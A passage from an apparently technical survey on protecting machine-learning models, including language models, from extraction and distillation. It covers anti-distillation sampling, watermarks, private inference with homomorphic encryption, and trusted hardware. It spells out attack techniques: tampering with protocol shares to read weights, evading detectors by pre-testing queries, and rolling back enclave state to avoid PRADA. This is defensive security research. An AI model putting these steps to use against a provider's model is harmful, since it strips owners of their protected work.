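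Because the protection is in the weights, Li and colleagues recommend it for openly released models too. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the last layer, or may be able to replace it with the public version's last layer if the owner started from a public model.

Other groups have since changed different parts of the model. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) adjusts the whole teacher, using a single setting to make it easier or harder to distil. The "undistillable" versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model scored about as well as the originals or better, and no measure fell by more than 0.7 points.

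In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on that corrects its scores for the next token. To keep the text fluent, they change only the scores of tokens that are already likely. The provider can turn the add-on up, down or off. Because a host could remove it and have the original model back, the method is closer to output alteration than DOGe is.

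OpenAI trains its models to refuse extraction attempts. This also changes the models' trained behaviour, but it protects their hidden reasoning and isn't meant to make the visible text less useful.

### Changing how the text is drawn

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that has the same aim as DOGe but leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the provider's software then draws one at random. The method changes the probabilities used in this draw, so it counts as output alteration rather than network modification.

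They use a stand-in for the student, and calculate in advance the direction g in which changing its weights would most increase its errors on a chosen task. For each possible next token, the provider then computes

Δ = [ log p(token, stand-in shifted slightly along g) − log p(token, stand-in) ] / ε,

where ε is the size of the shift. A token with a high Δ becomes more likely as the stand-in gets worse. Training on that token therefore pushes the stand-in in the harmful direction. The provider adds λΔ to the logarithm of the token's ordinary probability and draws from the result.

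Suppose the teacher would write "so" with a probability of 60% and "hence" with a probability of 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "hence", the probabilities become 43% and 57%. Both words still make sense, but over a long text the provider chooses many words because they harm the student's training.

In one test, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while producing text that left the student worse than before distillation. Sampling tokens more randomly harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The method must run the stand-in twice for every token. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter stand-in used by Savani and colleagues, that nearly doubles the computation, though it would matter much less for a very large teacher.

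Dao and colleagues found that this method, too, could produce reasoning that mixed languages and contained malformed fragments while the final answer stayed correct. They argue that tests should therefore measure fluency as well as accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) addresses the related problem of whether an attacker could detect the changes, and alters only a few influential passages of the reasoning.

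A third possibility is to rewrite the reasoning after the model has finished it, which avoids any risk to the correctness of the teacher's answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) does this and reports success against students of up to 32 billion parameters.

### An attacker who keeps training

Tests of these defences usually measure the student straight after distillation, but a serious competitor would probably train it further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against such an attacker in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

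They distilled a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters into a student with 0.5 billion, using three strengths of the defence. These cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The defence weakened the students at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings nearly matched a student distilled from unprotected text and outperformed one trained only with reinforcement learning.

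The gap remained at the strongest setting, but by then the teacher was nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. In this test, the defence therefore damaged the provider's network too much to be practical and left the attacker with almost no loss.

A likely explanation is that distillation gives the student a range of approaches to try, and reinforcement learning then strengthens those that work. The text can be imperfect and still be useful for this. The same group found that reasoning reconstructed from a model's visible summaries and answers was about as useful as the full original reasoning when reinforcement learning followed.

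The models were small and all the tests were in mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Reinforcement learning may repair less in subjects without clear right answers. Li and colleagues also measured their students without further training, so DOGe's large effect on students may shrink in the same way. This needs testing, because DOGe changes the text differently and did much less damage to the teacher's accuracy.

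### Watermarks prove copying afterwards

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner puts into a model's weights or answers to recognise a copy later. Ma and colleagues point out that a watermark can detect an infringement but doesn't prevent cloning. By the time the owner tests a suspect model, the competitor already has it.

A watermark in a network's weights doesn't carry over to a student model trained on the network's answers, because the student has its own weights. The watermark helps only against someone who took the file containing the weights, and that person may be able to obscure it. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) studies how an attacker could do this by adding dummy neurons that leave the predictions unchanged. One of its techniques splits a neuron into several substitutes, much as Szentannai and colleagues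 do to protect a network.

A pattern in the answers has a better chance of reaching the student. The provider of a language model can create one by making the model slightly favour certain words, which need not make the text worse for honest readers. But Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing the text often destroys such patterns, and an attacker can have another model rephrase everything before training on it. If the pattern survives, the provider has evidence for a legal claim, but the attacker still has a working model.

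## Why inspecting queries conflicts with private inference

Suppose a hospital pays a company to run patients' chest X-rays through a neural network. The hospital has to keep the scans confidential, and the company wants to keep its network private. With private inference, the company can compute an answer for each scan without seeing either, and the hospital gets the answer but not the network's weights.

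When private inference hides a hospital's scans from the company running the model, the company can't inspect them for signs of extraction. The hospital still receives the model's answers, and a dishonest client could use such answers to train a copy of the model.

### Computing on a scan the company can't see

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The hospital encrypts the scan with its own key and sends it. The company multiplies and adds the encrypted pixels using the network's weights, and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt.

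Additions and multiplications are enough to compute the weighted sums in a network, but not a ReLU. Early systems replaced the ReLU with a simpler function, such as squaring, which reduced accuracy. The encryption also adds random noise to each number, and the noise grows with every operation until the result can't be decrypted correctly. Newer schemes can reduce the noise and apply a function such as the ReLU in the same step, but this step is slow.

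Secure two-party computation divides the work between the client and the server. Many systems use homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and two-party computation for each ReLU. Chen and Fan (2022) describe the usual procedure in *SEEK*. The following example applies it to the two-neuron network used earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂) + 3·ReLU(5x₁ − x₂), with the input (2, 1). The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, and numbers from 500 to 999 stand for negative ones.

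1. The client encrypts 2 and 1 and sends them.
2. The server computes the neurons' totals, 10 and 9, in encrypted form. It subtracts two random numbers, say 637 and 214, and sends the results back.
3. The client decrypts them and gets 373 and 795. These numbers look random to the client, and the server's 637 and 214 are random too, but 373 + 637 and 795 + 214 give 10 and 9.
4. The two sides jointly compute each ReLU and again end up with one random-looking share each. They often use a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the calculation that the client can run without learning the values inside it.
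5. The client encrypts its shares and sends them. The server adds its own shares and computes the next layer, here 10 + 3·9. The client decrypts the answer, 37.

Private inference used to be extremely slow. *CHEETAH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pioneering system of 2016 took about 300 seconds to run a simple three-layer network, and that the fastest earlier system took 1,731 seconds to run VGG-16, an image classifier. It reports running VGG-16 about 140 times faster, in roughly 12 seconds. Large language models are still much harder to run privately. The commercial services described earlier read their customers' requests unencrypted, so for now the conflict mainly concerns smaller models.

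### What the guarantee means

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition of the guarantee in *SIMC 2.0*. For a network with weights w and a client's input x, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, such that

what the server sees(w, x) ≈ simulator(w).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two apart. The simulator never gets x, so the company could have produced everything it sees without the scan. Covert learning uses the same kind of definition, but there the attacker has to disguise the queries, while in private inference encryption hides every query, including suspicious ones.

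The definition has a direct consequence for detectors. Suppose the company applies some efficient test to what it sees, and the test raises an alarm with probability p(x) on input x and p₀ on the simulator's fake records. The guarantee requires p(x) to be within a negligible amount ε of p₀ for every x. For any attack query a and honest query h, it follows that

|p(a) − p(h)| ≤ 2ε.

A test that flags 0.1% of honest scans will therefore also flag about 0.1% of attack queries. Keeping longer records doesn't help, because the difference over n queries is at most about 2nε, which is still negligible for any realistic n.

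In the earlier parity example, an attacker who had to disguise the queries paid $140,000 instead of $9. With private inference, the attacker can send undisguised queries and pay $9 plus the cost of the encrypted computation. The attack no longer depends on honest clients' inputs being random bits, so it works just as well when those inputs are photographs.

The guarantee covers only the content of queries, so the company still sees who is paying, when each query arrives and how many there are. It also assumes that the company follows the protocol. Dong, Weng and colleagues point out in *Fusion* that most schemes make this assumption, although a real server might deviate from the protocol or use a worse model than advertised.

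### Three claims that can't all be true

The conflict comes from three claims, each of which seems reasonable:

1. Detecting extraction depends on the content of the queries.
2. The provider must learn the detector's verdict in order to act on it.
3. The provider learns nothing about the content of the queries.

If the verdict on a query depends on its content and the provider learns the verdict, the provider learns something about the content. A defence that works this way cannot also guarantee that the provider learns nothing about the client's queries.

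Without seeing the content of queries, a provider could still rely on payment details, connections, timing and the number of queries. Such evidence helped Anthropic link accounts in the campaigns described earlier, but it is much less useful against a patient attacker with one genuine account. In a test described below, the attacker needed only 4,000 queries, which a hospital sending 200 scans a day would reach in 20 days. A cap low enough to stop the attacker would make the service useless to the hospital.

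The provider could act on a verdict about a query without learning it, by computing the verdict in encrypted form and using it to change the encrypted answer. With a verdict v of 0 for an honest query and 1 for a suspicious one, the network could return (1 − v) · answer, so that a flagged client gets only zeros. Because the provider wouldn't know that this had happened, it couldn't ban the account, look for related ones or correct a mistake. A hospital with an unusual scanner might get useless answers until it complained. The detector would also have to run inside the slow encrypted computation, and an attacker who noticed the zeros could learn which queries to avoid.

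**Allowing the provider to learn the verdict.** The guarantee would then be that the provider learns nothing *except* the verdict. This sounds like a small concession, since a detector that flags 1% of honest scans reveals on average only about 0.08 bits per scan. But the average is misleading because many detectors look for unusual inputs, and some patients are unusual. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a rare disease, and the detector flags 40% of those but only 1% of scans overall. After an alarm, the probability that the patient has the disease is

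0.4 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 4%,

forty times what it was before. The hospital would also have to know what the detector does. If the company can choose any program it likes, the "verdict" could be whether the scan shows a tumour.

Client-side inspection moves the detector to the hospital, where a program checks the queries before they are encrypted. The program might run on a gateway in the hospital's network or, in the special case of on-device inspection, on the machine that sends the scans. This keeps the scan itself from leaving the hospital, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the program reports its verdict, the company learns the same bit as before. If it doesn't, the company has to trust software that an attacker can alter, because the attacker controls the machine it runs on.

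In *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues examined published detectors and repeatedly found that the server would be unable to read their results. For example, the stateful detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner measures how close each query is to earlier ones. A server could calculate that distance on encrypted images, but the result would be encrypted with the client's key, so only the client, who may be the attacker, could read it.

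They also argue that a server in private inference isn't allowed to alter its answers, because permission to tamper with the computation could help a malicious server recover a client's key. This objection applies to a server that departs from the agreed computation for particular clients, but not to output alteration in general. A provider can build rounding into the network before the service starts, and the protocol then computes the rounded network like any other.

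### Extraction through encrypted queries

Private inference protects the weights during the computation, but the model's outputs still reveal information about them. Carlini and colleagues noted this in 2020 and observed that researchers working on secure inference often assume, without saying so, that the outputs reveal little. Their setting, in which the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs, includes private inference.

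Their attack could be hard to use on some encrypted services because it needs very precise inputs and outputs. The service that Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked accepts only 16 levels of brightness per pixel (4 bits), so an attacker can't take tiny steps around a critical point. Its neurons also use a smooth function instead of the ReLU, so the network has no such points. Learning-based extraction doesn't need high precision or critical points.

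The service classifies handwritten digits using Concrete ML, a publicly available library for homomorphic encryption, and returns only the predicted digit. The attacker starts with 1,000 labelled images and makes several versions of each by adding 0.1, 0.2 and so on to the rescaled pixel values. It encrypts these versions, sends them to the service, and trains a copy on the original images and the service's predictions.

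| Pixels changed | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 85% |
| Only those in the digit | 4,000 | 88% |

The original network was 96% accurate after training on 50,000 images. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the original and the copy on different images, so the eight-point gap in accuracy is approximate.

This attack would be easy to notice on an ordinary service, because adding the same amount to every pixel each time produces the repeated distances that PRADA detects. Encryption hides this pattern, since even two encryptions of the same image look unrelated, so the attacker doesn't need to vary the images less regularly.

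The test is less convincing about how much the attacker gains. The attacker already had 1,000 labelled handwritten digits, and simple classifiers trained on that many often reach an accuracy in the high eighties. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a copy trained on these alone, so the 4,000 queries may have added very little. The argument that the server can't detect the attack doesn't depend on this result.

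### Hiding only part of a language model

Running a whole language model on encrypted data takes so long that practical versions encrypt only a small part of the computation. In Concrete ML's version of GPT-2 Small, an openly available model from OpenAI, the client runs most of the model on its own computer. It sends encrypted intermediate values to the server, which computes a single attention head (one of the parallel units that combine information from different words) and returns the result. The provider hopes to protect the model by keeping this part secret.

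Folkerts and Tsoutsos tested this protection in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*. They sent random numbers to the encrypted head and trained a replacement with the same structure on the results. The replacement's mean squared error was 0.0020 with 1,000 queries and 0.0018 with 50,000. They attribute most of the latter error to the rounding that the encryption requires.

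The attack needs few queries because each answer contains many numbers. The head has three 768 × 64 weight matrices, or 147,456 weights. Each query returns 8 × 64 = 512 numbers, so 1,000 queries return 512,000, more than three for every weight. An image classifier that returns only a label gives the attacker far less information per query.

An attacker can't determine all the exact weights from the answers, although Folkerts and Tsoutsos describe the result as recovering them. Two of the three matrices affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs give the same answers. This makes no practical difference to the attacker, who only needs a head that behaves the same way.

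They estimate that 1,000 queries would fit into a single prompt of 4,096 tokens, counting one token per query. Each of their inputs covered eight tokens, so two prompts is a better estimate. Either way, no plausible cap on queries would stop the attack. A detector would have to run on encrypted values, and it is unclear what it should look for, since its inputs would be intermediate numbers instead of words. They suggest keeping a larger part of the model on the server, which would make private inference slower.

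### Clients who break the protocol

In the attacks on Concrete ML, the client follows the protocol and cheats only in its choice of inputs. A client that also cheats during the computation can learn much more from each query. In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed that such a client could extract a network with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on an ordinary service.

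The client cheats by changing its shares. In the two-neuron example, it holds 795 as its share of the second neuron's total. If it uses 895 instead, the total going into the ReLU rises by 100. The server can't detect the change because it never sees the client's share.

This gives the client control over every neuron. By adding 100 before the ReLU and subtracting 100 afterwards, it makes the neuron pass on its total unchanged, even if the total is negative. By subtracting 100 before the ReLU, it turns the neuron off. It can also add 1 to a neuron's output. Six queries are then enough to find all six weights:

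| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | passes on its total | off | 2 |
| (0, 1) | passes on its total | off | 6 |
| (1, 0) | off | passes on its total | 15 |
| (0, 1) | off | passes on its total | −3 |
| (0, 0) | off, then 1 added | off | 1 |
| (0, 0) | off | off, then 1 added | 3 |

The last two answers are the weights on the neurons' outputs, 1 and 3. Dividing the other answers by them gives (2, 6) and (5, −1). The client doesn't have to search for critical points or work out signs. It also finds the true scale of each neuron, which an ordinary client can't do.

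This attack needs the network's numerical scores. Zhang and colleagues had suggested returning only the label as a defence against extraction, and Chen and Fan attacked services that do this. Their client first finds an input for which two classes are tied. Suppose a neuron has a total of −4. The client adds a gradually larger number to it. Up to 4, the neuron stays off and the tie holds, but beyond 4 the neuron switches on and the tie breaks, so the client learns the total from labels alone. For a positive total, the client subtracts a number before the ReLU and adds the same number afterwards, and the tie breaks when that number exceeds the total. Once the client knows the totals going into and out of a layer, it can solve for the weights.

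On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, this took fewer than 50 queries per weight, with an average error below 0.03%. The network has about 11.7 million weights, so copying all of them would take up to about 585 million queries. These would cost $585,000 at a tenth of a cent each, and take more than 18 years at one second each. With full scores for 1,000 classes, the *Muse* attack would need only about 11,700 queries, if Chen and Fan's rate for it also held for this network. Returning only labels therefore makes the attack much more expensive, though still possible.

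### Checking the protocol without reading the query

*Muse* also includes a defence. In slides on the same work, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues say they protect against dishonest clients but still trust the server to follow the protocol, because a service has one server but many clients, who have different motives and can easily stay anonymous.

The server chooses a secret number α and gives each value the two sides share a tag equal to α times the value. If α is 7 and the value is 10, the tag is 70. Each side holds only a share of the value and a share of the tag, so neither can read them. A client that raises the value by 100 must also raise the tag by 700, but it doesn't know α. Its chance of guessing α is about one in p, where p is the number of values the arithmetic allows. In the version by Xu and colleagues, the server combines the checks for all layers into one and withholds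 its share of the final answer if the check fails.

Here the server does learn a verdict and act on it, apparently without breaking the guarantee. The verdict depends on whether the client followed the protocol. An honest client always passes, whatever scan it sends, so the verdict reveals nothing about its input. An extraction detector can't work this way, because the queries it is meant to flag are valid inputs.

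At first, the protection required far more resources. *Muse* was much faster than general-purpose protocols with similar security, but Xu and colleagues estimate that it used at least 15 times the total resources of a comparable system that trusted the client. Much of this work can be done before the client has an input, and the rest took only about twice as long as in the comparable system. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) then reduced the communication by a factor of 23 to 29 in *SIMC*, and report that it was faster than the best system that trusted its clients. *SIMC 2.0* was another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster on several image classifiers. However, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) write in *RobPI* that most current methods assume honest clients.

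A provider that uses private inference should therefore choose a protocol such as *Muse* or *SIMC*, which limits a dishonest client to what it could learn from ordinary answers. The client can still send 4,000 altered digits or 50,000 photographs and train a copy of the model on the answers.

### Weaker promises of privacy

Some providers also describe their services as private even though they can technically read the queries. Whether inspection conflicts with this privacy depends on what the provider has promised.

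Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store requests and answers after processing them. It can still read each request while the model runs, so a stateless detector can check the request and the provider can refuse to answer. Stateful detectors are harder to reconcile with such a contract. PRADA needs earlier images for comparison, while HODA needs only a few counts per client, which a contract might allow even if it forbids keeping the images. An investigator comparing requests from thousands of accounts needs much more data than HODA does.

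The exceptions in a contract matter as much as the retention period. A clause that lets the provider keep flagged requests for abuse investigations makes inspection possible, but customers who trigger false alarms lose the promised deletion. A hospital should ask whether the exception covers only the detector's verdict or also the scan, how long the provider keeps the data, and whether employees can look at it.

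Confidential hardware offers stronger protection. The processor isolates a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and gives the client evidence of which program is running. The client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. If the program includes a detector and sends its verdicts to the provider, the provider can act on them without reading the queries, but it does learn the verdicts. The client's privacy therefore depends on what the program allows to leave the protected memory.

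Zhang and colleagues cite the US health-privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as reasons for private inference, because both restrict the sharing of sensitive information. Such laws limit what a company may do with data it can read, but they don't make inspection technically impossible. A company that inspects scans to protect its own model needs a legal justification. A hospital that relies on the law or a contract can seek a remedy after a breach, but it still has to trust the company with readable scans, which private inference makes unnecessary.

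## Defending a model whose owner cannot read the queries

Each proposed solution to the conflict between query inspection and private inference drops one of the three assumptions that create it. Some defences don't depend on the content of queries, some hide the result of the inspection from the provider, and others promise the client slightly less privacy.

### Networks that need no detector

An owner who modifies the network doesn't have to detect attacks. The provider runs the modified network on encrypted inputs just as it would run the original, and learns nothing extra about the client. The protection depends on how well the modification resists extraction. Train to Defend, for example, offers little protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

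Train to Defend and the nasty teacher change only the weights, so a query takes no longer than before, encrypted or not. Adding structure to the network can make an encrypted query much slower. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a classifier that several organisations train together and then keep encrypted, so that none of them can read its final layer. The server has to restore the encrypted numbers from time to time to keep them usable. One restoration takes about 23 seconds on a single processor core, and a round of comparisons between encrypted numbers needs about ten restorations.

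A ReLU is also a comparison, between the neuron's total and zero. The decoy network that Chabanne and colleagues insert needs little computation on an ordinary server. But if each of its four layers needed one round of comparisons at that speed, the decoy would add about 15 minutes to every encrypted query. Other protocols compute a ReLU much faster, but every extra layer still adds time or traffic.

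Ensembles that disagree on unusual inputs have a similar problem. A server that can't see the input can't choose which network should answer, so it would have to run them all and combine the answers under encryption.

The provider can also withhold the scores and return only the label, which costs nothing on an ordinary service. Under encryption the server has to find the highest score without seeing any of them. Kanpak and colleagues measured this for a classifier with four classes:

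| Answer returned | Time per query, one core | Queries needed for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.6 seconds | 769 |
| Label only | 443 seconds | about 12,000 to 200,000 |

The last column covers several tasks, and a copy made from labels agrees with the original on only 90% of inputs. The 769 queries suffice because the hidden part is a single linear layer on 768 features that the client computes itself. The provider therefore uses 170 times as much computing time to make the attacker send 16 to 260 times as many queries. At 443 seconds each, 12,000 queries sent one at a time take about two months, so the slowness also limits the attacker. A graphics processor would reduce the time per query to an estimated 56 seconds.

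### Noise and the 91.88% figure

The provider can add random noise to the encrypted scores before returning them. Addition is one of the least computationally demanding operations under homomorphic encryption. The provider treats every query alike, so it does not need to decide whether a query is part of an attack.

RobPI, by Xue and colleagues, works this way and reports that it reduces attack success by about 91.9%. That figure is for attacks that try to make the network misclassify a picture, not for extraction. For example, an attacker might want a face-recognition system to take a stranger for an administrator. The attacker changes the picture slightly, checks whether the score for the correct class has fallen, and keeps the change if it has.

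The figure comes from a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 74.55% accurate on unaltered pictures with the noise defence in place. Attackers had up to 300 queries per picture to make the classifier assign it to a particular wrong class, and 91.88% of their attempts failed. Without the noise, only about 6% failed. When attackers could aim for any wrong class, 63% of attempts failed with the noise.

If a change to the picture moves a score by A, and the noise has size σ, the noise makes the change appear to have the opposite effect with probability

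½ − ½ · erf( |A| / 2σ ).

With noise of σ = 0.1, a change of 0.05 appears to go the wrong way 36% of the time. An honest client is much less affected, because the gap between the two highest scores is usually above 0.5 on CIFAR-10. At a gap of 0.5, the noise swaps the top two classes about once in 5,000 queries.

The same difference in sensitivity should hinder attacks that calculate weights, though Xue and colleagues did not test extraction. At the crease in the two-neuron network, an attacker who takes steps of 0.1 measures a quantity of 0.2. Noise of 0.1 on each answer produces an error of about 0.24, which is larger than the quantity itself. The attacker can reduce the error to 1% of the quantity by repeating all three queries 15,000 times and averaging the answers. With steps ten times longer, the attacker needs only 150 repeats. Even so, repeating the three million queries of the 2020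 attack 150 times would cost $450,000 at a tenth of a cent per query.

An ordinary service can stop attackers from averaging out its noise by giving the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same input. With private inference, the service can't recognise a repeat because each encryption of an input looks different. Xue and colleagues found that averaging three answers lowered the attackers' failure rate from 91.88% to 83.52%. Averaging five raised it to 91.98%, because the 300-query limit allowed only 60 changes at five queries each. An attacker with a higher query limit would presumably do better.

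One suggestion is to add noise with a non-zero average, which raised the failure rate from 83.52% to 90.74%. It is unclear why this should help, because adding the same constant to both answers doesn't change the difference between them.

Noise is much less effective against distillation. It rarely changes the label, and in the tests of QUEEN described earlier, noise that left the labels unchanged lowered the best copy's accuracy by only one percentage point.

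### Running the detector under encryption

Adaptive misinformation would suit a provider that wants to change the encrypted answers to suspicious queries without seeing which queries were flagged, because it needs no record of earlier queries. The server could mix the right and wrong answers in encrypted form, but it would have to run a second network for every query and approximate the confidence test. An attacker could still learn from the wrong answers which queries to avoid.

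If the provider wants the verdict, the client in a two-party protocol can send its share of the result, and a secret tag like the one in Muse would let the provider detect whether the client had changed that share. With homomorphic encryption alone, only the client can decrypt the verdict, so the client would have to prove that it had reported the verdict correctly.

Running an extraction detector inside secure computation remains a proposal, since nobody appears to have published measurements of a complete one. The timings in *HE-OFT* suggest how long it might take. Finding the highest of four scores takes two rounds of comparisons, each lasting more than three minutes on one core. A simple threshold test needs one round, plus the time the detector takes to compute the value being tested.

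**How one-bit verdicts add up.** A provider that receives a yes-or-no verdict on a query learns at most one bit. It can learn more if the client sends the same scan again after the detector has changed. Suppose a network estimates the patient's age from the scan as 77, which is 01001101 in eight binary digits. The provider runs eight versions of the detector, each of which raises an alarm if a particular digit is 1:

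| Digit stands for | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The alarms add up to 64 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 77, so the eight verdicts together identified the age, although no single one did. The provider can cause errors, and software often resends a request automatically after an error.

A detector that appears legitimate can leak information in the same way. If the provider changes only the alarm threshold, eight verdicts on the same scan can place its suspicion score at one of 256 levels. A hospital should therefore know exactly which test runs and refuse to resend a scan after the test has changed. Giving one verdict for each batch of a hundred scans would reveal less than giving one for each scan.

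### Why a history makes this harder

Private inference gives a provider another reason to prefer a detector that doesn't store past queries, such as SAME by Xie and colleagues. To run PRADA, a server that can't see a query's predicted class has to compare the query with the stored queries for every class. It also can't tell which queries PRADA would discard, so it has to store them all.

An encrypted query in *HE-OFT* takes up 7.5 MiB. Stored as they arrive, 3,000 of them need about 22 GiB, compared with the 1 to 20 MB that PRADA needs for a client's unencrypted records. Finding the closest of the 3,000 takes twelve rounds of comparisons, or about 50 minutes on one core at the speeds Kanpak and colleagues report, not counting the time to compute the distances. This falls to around three minutes if the parties holding the key help restore the encrypted numbers, but those parties have to stay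 online.

HODA's record would be easier to keep, since it consists of a few counts that the server could update by addition. The provider could then learn a single verdict after every 100 queries. But for each query, HODA also has to find the label that each of at least five saved copies of the network predicts, and in *HE-OFT* finding one label among only four classes took seven minutes.

Comparing accounts is harder still, because each client normally encrypts under its own key, and a server can't directly combine numbers encrypted under different keys. Multi-key encryption schemes allow this, but every client whose key is involved has to help decrypt the result.

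### Proofs about a hidden query

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the provider that a hidden input obeys a rule without revealing anything else about it. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) describes such proofs for private statistics, where servers hold only shares of each client's data and must check that the data comes from an allowed set. *PoCoFL* (2026) applies the idea to clients who train a model together and must show that their private data meets a stated policy. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the reverse case, where the provider proves to the client that an answer came from the promised model.

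Such a proof avoids the conflict if every honest query obeys the rule. If the rule is that each pixel lies between 0 and 255, for example, the provider learns only that the client sent a valid image. Kanpak and colleagues say that, to handle dishonest clients, their system would need proofs of this kind showing that the client knows what it encrypted, that the encryption noise is small enough, and that the features are within range, but they did not build them.

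A valid query can still help an attacker. In an example from *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), a laboratory scores patients by a weighted sum of four biomarkers plus a constant. A hospital can recover the whole formula with five artificial queries, one with every biomarker set to 0 and four with a single biomarker set to 1 and the rest to 0. A rule that requires medically plausible values might block those five, but queries with the biomarker values of almost any five real patients work just as well, as ordinary queries did for the 50-feature sum earlier.

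The rule could instead require the query to pass an extraction detector. Honest clients with unusual scans would then fail, and the provider would learn as much from a missing proof as from an alarm. The client would also normally need the detector to produce the proof, so an attacker could study the detector.

Checking where the input came from might work better. If an approved scanner digitally signed every image, the hospital could prove that the encrypted scan carried a valid signature. This check would accept every genuine scan, however rare the patient's condition, and reject random noise, altered images and closely spaced points around a crease. An attacker could still distil the model with real scans, and someone who extracted the scanner's signing key could sign any input. This is only an idea for private inference, and the proofs would require extra computation.

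### Checking a result without reading it

Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, check the server's hidden computation rather than the client's query. In their setting, a model's owner hires another company to run it under encryption. That company can help a dishonest client by returning the encrypted weights in place of the answer. The owner then helps to decrypt what looks like an ordinary result, and the client receives the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack.

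Their remedy uses the fact that one encrypted message holds a long list of numbers, in positions called slots:

1. The owner hides random test values in some of the slots, alongside the client's input.
2. The server applies the model to the input and a random function to the test values, without knowing which are which.
3. The client decrypts the test results in masked form and sends the owner a hash of them.
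4. If the hash matches the owner's own calculation, the owner reveals the mask and the client reads its answer.

If d slots hold the client's data and m hold tests, a server that replaces k numbers with weights escapes detection with a probability of at most about

( d / (d + m) )ᵏ.

With 32 tests in 1,024 slots, a client can steal ten weights in one answer unnoticed up to 73% of the time, and 128 weights up to 1.7% of the time. Sperling and Kulkarni give only this kind of analysis and report no running times.

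The verdict the owner learns concerns numbers the owner chose, so it doesn't directly reveal the client's scan. One weakness is the hash, which hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. A dishonest owner could direct the client to the slots containing the client's own answer, and might then recover that answer if it had few possible values.

Kanpak and colleagues prove that a party holding only part of the key can't use a message's contents to decide whether to help decrypt it. They suggest that a checker repeat the server's calculation on the same encrypted inputs and compare the two results bit for bit. This exposes any substitution without decrypting anything, but the checker has to repeat the full calculation for every query. With four classes, all the secret weights fit in one encrypted message, so a single unchecked answer could reveal them.

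Neither check affects an attacker who sends valid queries and trains a copy on correct answers, because the server has done nothing wrong.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware promises the client less than encryption does, but it lets a detector run on ordinary numbers at close to ordinary speed.

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) runs the model on the client's own computer, inside an isolated part of memory called an enclave. The provider sends encrypted weights that only the enclave can decrypt, and the client's data never leaves the computer. An extraction detector inside the enclave can itself refuse to answer a query, so the provider doesn't have to learn the verdict.

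They put PRADA inside the enclave, with Intel's SGX technology and 3,000 stored images:

| Images | Delay inside the enclave | Delay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 35 ms | 2.6 ms |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 38 ms | 10.1 ms |
| Traffic signs | 2.2 s | 0.44 s |

The image classifier VGG-16 took 1.1 seconds inside the enclave and 0.7 outside. These delays are tiny compared with those of encrypted computation. Hanzlik and colleagues measured PRADA's running time but not how many attacks it caught. They also tested a different detector, which looks for queries designed to reveal a network's architecture. It caught all 500 such queries and wrongly flagged none of 500 ordinary digits, but the attack was not designed to evade detection.

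A defence that relies on a query history is vulnerable here too, because SGX stores the enclave's encrypted state on the client's disk, where the client can replace it with an older copy. PRADA flags no one until it has recorded more than 100 distances, so a client who restored the original file after every 90 queries would never trigger it. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this and point to hardware counters that would reveal an old copy.

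They also warned that a recent attack had broken the whole SGX generation they used, and that nobody should rely on it in practice. Others may repair a particular flaw, but the client still owns the machine and has unlimited time to attack it. Putting the enclave on the provider's server avoids that problem, but the client must then trust that the provider hasn't tampered with its own hardware.

### Inspection on the client's machine

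Without an enclave, the client can read, change or leave out the program that inspects queries on the device. *SODA* (2023) notes that PRADA, when run on a device, relies on the platform's security to isolate it.

A client who can't remove the detector can still study it. If the detector wrongly accepts 1% of attack queries, an attacker who needs 50,000 accepted queries can generate five million, test them on a private copy of the detector without the provider seeing, and send only those that pass. At ten milliseconds per query, the tests take 14 hours.

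Sending out some detectors would also expose the model they are meant to protect. HODA consists largely of copies of the network saved during training, the last of which may be the finished model. FDINet relies on the network's internal features. A provider could safely send out only a detector that reveals little about the model, which rules out some of the better ones.

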